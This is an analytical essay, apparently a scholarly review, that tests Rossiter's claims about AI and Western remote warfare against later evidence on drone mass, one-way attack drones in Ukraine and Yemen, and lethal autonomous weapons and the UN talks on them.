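The "fallacy of the last move" is the part of Lin's article most relevant to Rossiter's argument. It is the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will not find an answer. In 1971 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called missiles with several independently aimed warheads the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon had its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. Anyone who accepts that countermeasures wore down the first advantage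 in precision strike needs a reason to think they would not do the same to an advantage from AI.

But Lin is not a pessimist about technology. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for GPS, the American satellite navigation system, because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. In 1991 the portable sets weighed eight kilograms. Yet GPS proved so useful that it is now part of nearly every American mobile platform, and the military worries about depending on it too much.

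### The doubt after five years

Rossiter's article appeared more than five years ago, so its "near term" has passed by most definitions. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* criticizes analysts for rarely checking predictions about new weapons once those weapons reach the battlefield. Some of those predictions now look wrong. Enthusiasts called hypersonic missiles revolutionary, but Lin notes that Ukraine has intercepted many of Russia's and that the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

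AI has a better record. Lin lists several systems that work:

- Software for early-warning satellites detects missiles sooner and tracks them for longer.
- A radar warning receiver on a fighter aircraft identifies threats faster and more accurately than older models.
- A maintenance programme monitors more than 3,000 US Air Force aircraft and predicts which parts will fail.

These cases show that AI was useful to Western forces within a few years of 2021, but they barely affect Rossiter's narrower claim, because none of the systems chooses a target. The radar receiver comes closest to the problem he describes, since it could help aircraft survive near modern air defences. But it warns a pilot inside the aircraft, so it does not make the fighting any more remote.

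The doubt is weakest where a person has already picked the target. Software that takes over from a jammed operator in the last stretch of a small drone's flight does not have to work out what a tank is. It only has to keep the same object in view for a few seconds, which is a far easier job than finding one tank among thousands of vehicles. Even so, the fibre-optic drones that spread from Ukraine to Mali suggest that software has not made the human operator dispensable. If it reliably handled every last stretch, there would be less reason to trail kilometres of fibre behind a drone. (Not no reason: fibre also lets the operator change his mind.)

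Claims for AI need the most care when they concern target selection, because producing targets faster is easily mistaken for selecting them better. Suppose a team of analysts with 20 working hours a day proposes ten targets, nine of them correct. Software then helps the team propose 100 a day and raises accuracy to 95 percent. Selection has improved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from one a day to five, and the time available to check each target has fallen from two hours to 12 minutes. The important question is whether the accuracy would hold with so little time for checking. Counting the targets produced cannot answer that question or Suchman's objection about legitimate targets.

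Rossiter and Layton were still cautious in 2024, writing that the revolutionary effect of robots on the battlefield was largely potential for the near term. They avoided predicting exactly how or when it would arrive. According to a review by a US Air Force officer, they expect AI that adapts as it learns to change war most in the long run, and regard its unpredictability as the greatest difficulty. An air force can test a batch of identical bombs and have some confidence in the next thousand, but software that keeps changing as it learns may need testing again after each change. Some of what it learns will also come from the enemy's actions.

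## Rossiter's long-term doubt: mass and autonomous weapons

In his second objection, Rossiter accepts for the sake of argument the optimists' claim, which he disputed in his first, that AI will get past its technical problems and work well in war. Even then, he argues, it might favour ways of fighting that are "antithetical" to the Western model. He gives two examples: relying on mass instead of precision, and deploying lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) widely. An army could adopt either without the other. It could send a thousand cheap drones to coordinates that an officer has typed in, with none choosing its own target, or it could use a single very expensive aircraft that does choose its own targets.

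### Why cheap autonomy rewards numbers

Bronk and Watling (2024), in *Mass Precision Strike*, point out that guided weapons used to be so costly and complicated that commanders had to ration them. Electronics have since become far cheaper, so an army that wants more weapons no longer has to accept less accurate ones. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980.

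Large numbers of drones still need people to fly them. Davis compares the Javelin anti-tank missile with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. One Javelin costs as much as 130 of these drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 hits. But this comparison counts only the hardware. If each attempt takes a pilot 20 minutes (an invented figure), 130 attempts take about 43 hours of skilled work. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that letting one person control many drones would remove this limit. AI that does some of the flying is therefore worth most to the side with the most drones.

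A rough calculation shows how numbers can beat quality. In an April 2026 article for Asia Times, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn put the American Tomahawk cruise missile at $2 million and Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, at $20,000 to $50,000. The chances of getting through are invented here. Say the missile has a 50 percent chance, while air defences shoot down 90 percent of the drones. For $2 million, the attacker can expect:

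- one missile: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 hits
- forty drones at $50,000: 40 × 0.1 = 4 hits

If each drone's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 98.5 percent.

The drones' hits are smaller, though. A Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosive and a Tomahawk about 450, so the expected weight of explosive that arrives is 200 kilograms for the drones and 225 for the missile. Because the totals are so close, the choice depends on the target. Four small explosions could set a refinery on fire in four places but might do very little to a bunker.

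Better defences can also reverse the result. The drones keep their lead in hits until the defender shoots down 98.75 percent of them, and at 99 percent they score only 0.4 hits. The defender's difficulty is paying for this. *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* gives the price of one short-range air-to-air missile as at least $225,000. Stopping 36 drones with one such missile each would cost over $8 million, four times what the attacker spent. With $5,000 interceptors (another invented figure), it would cost $180,000, far less than the attacker spent.

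Assuming that the defence always stops 90 percent also overstates how well it performs against large attacks. Davis draws on the naval analyst Wayne Hughes, whose equations treat missiles as arriving in salvos and limit how many the defender can stop in each. Suppose a battery has 36 interceptors ready and never misses. It stops 36 of 40 drones, but if 80 arrive together, 44 get through.

None of this requires much AI. The Shahed flies to a fixed point that somebody chose before launch. Bronk and Watling define a swarm as four or more drones that exchange data and coordinate in flight, and they warn that the necessary sensors, radio links and computers raise the price of each drone. Russia often gets a similar effect by timing its launches so that ordinary Shaheds arrive from several directions at once. AI favours mass only as long as the AI is cheap. In the example above, if autonomy raised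 the price of a drone to $400,000 without improving its chances, $2 million would buy only five drones and half an expected hit, no better than the missile.

### Weapons that are both numerous and accurate

Three years after the AI article, Rossiter returned to the subject of mass with Marcel Plichta, a former US defence intelligence analyst. Plichta and Rossiter (2024) complain that drone scholars concentrate on sophisticated aircraft, which are expensive and therefore few. They argue that one-way attack drones offer "affordable mass precision" and have more power to shape wars than scholars recognise. They conclude from recent and ongoing conflicts that these drones bring tactical gains and can, "under certain circumstances", have strategic effects when an attacker uses them against the enemy's homeland.

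Plichta describes several cases in a shorter article, Wavell Room's *Ukraine’s One Way Attack Drones* (2024). Ukraine's first known one-way drone strike inside Russia was on 22 June 2022, when a drone, probably a converted civilian model, set fire to an oil refinery in Rostov. Russia has used one-way attack drones against Ukraine, the Houthi movement in Yemen has used them in the Red Sea, and Iran has used them against Israel. They are slow and fairly easy to shoot down, but they fly hundreds of miles, so the defender has to protect everything within that distance. Cheap defences usually have a short range. The Royal Navy's Dragonfire laser reportedly costs £10 a shot, but its only public range figure comes from a test at about two miles.

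This work undermines much of the contrast Rossiter drew in 2021. "Mass over precision" suggests that an army must choose between the two, but newer drones are both numerous and accurate, a combination Horowitz and Kahn call "precise mass". Precision in the Western model was also a way to manage with few weapons, however, and cheap drones end that reliance on small numbers even when every drone is accurate. Rossiter's contrast holds up better as one between few weapons and many.

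A second complication is that "precise" can mean able to hit a fixed target or able to find and follow a moving one. Bronk and Watling explain that long-range drones take too long to arrive to be practical against moving targets. They can hit a particular building but can't hunt for a truck. An FPV drone can chase a truck, but only because a pilot steers it. AI might one day let long-range drones search for targets and short-range drones operate without a pilot. Drones with those abilities would test Rossiter's prediction much better than the ones that have done most of the damage so far.

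### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown that armies will use drones in large numbers. Russia had launched 3,700 Shahed drones by December 2023, according to *The drone revolution?*, a comparison of three recent wars. By February 2025 it was launching about 140 a day, enough to match that total in under four weeks. Davis reported in December 2025 that Ukraine could afford to make four million drones a year, and that one Ukrainian firm was making more than 30,000 a month. By comparison, total American production of 155-millimetre artillery shells was 50,000 a month.

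Small drones account for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine has damaged or destroyed, according to a RUSI estimate quoted in CTC Sentinel (2025). But a tally of which weapon struck each vehicle omits whatever stopped the vehicle or revealed its position. Bronk and Watling stress that drones still depend on artillery, electronic warfare and air defence.

Ukraine's long-range campaign is closer to what Rossiter had in mind. In *Precise mass in action* (2025), Plichta studied its attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm, even though air defences could shoot the drones down. Some of the harm was indirect, as Russia moved scarce air defences away from other tasks and hung nets around its factories. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia and Ukraine’s Strategic Droning Campaigns* estimates that the attacks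 damaged 10 to 15 percent of Russian oil facilities and perhaps raised diesel prices by a fifth, but describes this as far less serious than what Russia did to Ukraine's energy supply.

These weapons have done severe damage, but neither side has found a quick way to win with them. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Russia first tried to defeat Ukraine quickly from the air and ended up in a long effort to wear down its economy. Bronk and Watling doubt that massing one type of long-range drone can be decisive, because the defender adapts first. In mid-2023, a new system for steering or controlling drones worked at its best for about two weeks.

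They also show that mass precision costs more than the drones themselves. Planners need maps, intelligence on air defences and an almost live picture of where the enemy is jamming. Over a wide area, that picture realistically has to come from satellites. For some missions, handing the drones to a dedicated specialist unit also raised the success rate from 10 percent to as much as 70 percent. A rich state with good satellites and well-trained crews may therefore get far more from the same drone than a poor one. This is a serious point in the optimists' favour, since it means that the expensive network built for precision strike has kept much of its value.

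### Western forces take up cheap drones

According to Horowitz and Kahn, the United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to produce a drone called LUCAS, which it first used in the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran. They now think that any military that fails to invest in such weapons puts itself at risk. In 2024, Plichta urged Britain to sell attack drones to NATO's eastern members, or help develop them, partly because the drones are easier to store and maintain than conventional long-range missiles and alarm opponents less.

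American forces have used LUCAS, a copy of an Iranian drone, which makes it hard to argue that mass is foreign to Western warfare. But LUCAS did not replace the Tomahawk, and one new weapon is weak evidence that the generals no longer prefer a few excellent machines. Western governments also have a strategic reason to be uneasy, since they originally relied on precision to counter an enemy with greater numbers. If numbers matter again, so do factories, and Davis asks what will happen when China decides to mass-produce drones for war. Western forces might keep fighting from a distance and still lose their advantage.

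Massing drones is very different from massing soldiers. Davis argues that cheap sensors and drones make it deadly to gather troops within their reach, so an army has to stay dispersed until it has suppressed them, then concentrate quickly to take an objective and disperse again. Large numbers of weapons may therefore give a casualty-averse government another reason to keep its soldiers back, though it would still need soldiers to take ground.

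### The dispute over a drone revolution

Some scholars doubt that any of this is a revolution. Stephen Biddle has long argued that armies succeed by dispersing, taking cover and combining different weapons to suppress the enemy, and that new technology fits into this method without replacing it. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argue that drones have no significant advantage over air defences. Their view can be reconciled with Plichta's, since defences can stop most drones and still be ruinously expensive.

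*The drone revolution?* sets out this debate and tests it on three wars. In Ukraine, drones changed the battlefield but could not decide the outcome, because both sides had committed large modern armies to aims they would not give up. In Ethiopia in 2021, larger drones helped save a government whose opponents had come within about 80 miles of the capital. In Yemen, the Houthis carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks between 2015 and 2022, many of them deep inside Saudi Arabia. The Saudis eventually accepted a truce and restored relations with Iran.

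The Saudi case probably matters most for Western governments, which have also usually fought wars of choice. Saudi Arabia could stop fighting without risking its existence, and attacks on its territory gave it a reason to. This fits Plichta and Rossiter's condition about the enemy's homeland. It is harder to say how much drones contributed, because the Houthis also fired missiles and the Saudi ground campaign had stalled. The case is better evidence that cheap weapons can make intervention unattractive than that they can win a war by themselves.

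### Handing over the choice of target

Rossiter's other example is autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. A person who selects a target can be asked to justify the choice and can call off the attack if something changes, whereas a person who launches an autonomous weapon approves a type of target and a search area, and may never see what the weapon attacks. Leaving this choice to the weapon strains two norms that Western armed forces profess: that people control the use of force, and that attackers distinguish combatants from civilians.

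When Iraqi soldiers tried to surrender to a drone in 1991, its operator could see what they were doing. An autonomous weapon would have had to recognise the surrender itself. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss note in their chapter for E-International Relations that the legal definition of a civilian is not written in a form that is easy to program. The conflict is less acute for a weapon that attacks only warships in open sea, so Rossiter's point is strongest where fighters and civilians live side by side.

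But Bode and Huelss see such weapons as "an extreme version of remote warfare" rather than a break with the Western way of fighting. They argue that autonomy adds to the physical and emotional distance drones already create, and also creates cognitive distance, in which operators lose the ability to doubt the machine's output. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a missile. The crew had the final decision to fire but lacked the information to question the system. Bode and Huelss cite a count of at least 154 weapons systems with autonomous features that support targeting, and argue that human control was often far from meaningful long before anyone fielded a "killer robot".

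Their history is more persuasive about what armed forces do than about what they would accept. An air defence crew has seconds to react and mostly expects to fire at missiles and aircraft, so tolerating automation there does not commit a government to letting software target people in a town. Bode and Huelss answer that practice can change norms without anyone openly deciding to change them. They believe the use of drones did this by making targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. If they are right, LAWS could become compatible with Western norms within twenty years, even if they conflict with those norms today.

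Governments have not settled the matter. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not ban autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiating a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that it was Russia that blocked formal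 negotiations. The American position, at least, does not suggest that the US government regards autonomous weapons as alien to its way of war.

### What "antithetical" requires

Whether these methods contradict the Western model depends on which feature one takes to define it. The table compares a Reaper strike with three alternatives, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Feature | Reaper strike | Long-range one-way drone | FPV drone | Cheap autonomous swarm launched from afar |
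|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators far from danger | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Accurate | Yes | Yes, against fixed targets | Yes, with a skilled pilot | Depends on the software |
| Few, costly weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person chooses each target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

If the Western model is essentially about sparing one's own soldiers, as it is for Shaw, the swarm suits it very well, because a government could attack without risking a pilot or worrying much about losing the machines. If the model depends on having a few excellent weapons, the swarm contradicts it, but so does LUCAS, which the United States has already used. If the model requires a person to choose each target, large numbers are compatible with it and only the autonomy is a problem.

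Rossiter puts precise force from a distance at the centre of the model. Swarms fit it at least partly, because they strike from a distance, but their precision depends on how well the software recognises targets. "Antithetical" is therefore too strong a word for mass alone. It better describes weapons that choose their own targets, provided that Western governments mean what they say about human control.

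The FPV drone may be the hardest case for remote warfare, although it has a human pilot and is very accurate. With a fibre-optic cable it reaches only about 20 kilometres, and Bronk and Watling report that artillery in Ukraine fires on drone operators' antennae every day. A Western army that relied on these drones would have to put its operators back within range of enemy artillery. Longer range and software that needs no constant link could let operators work out of danger, so here more autonomy would make the fighting more remote.
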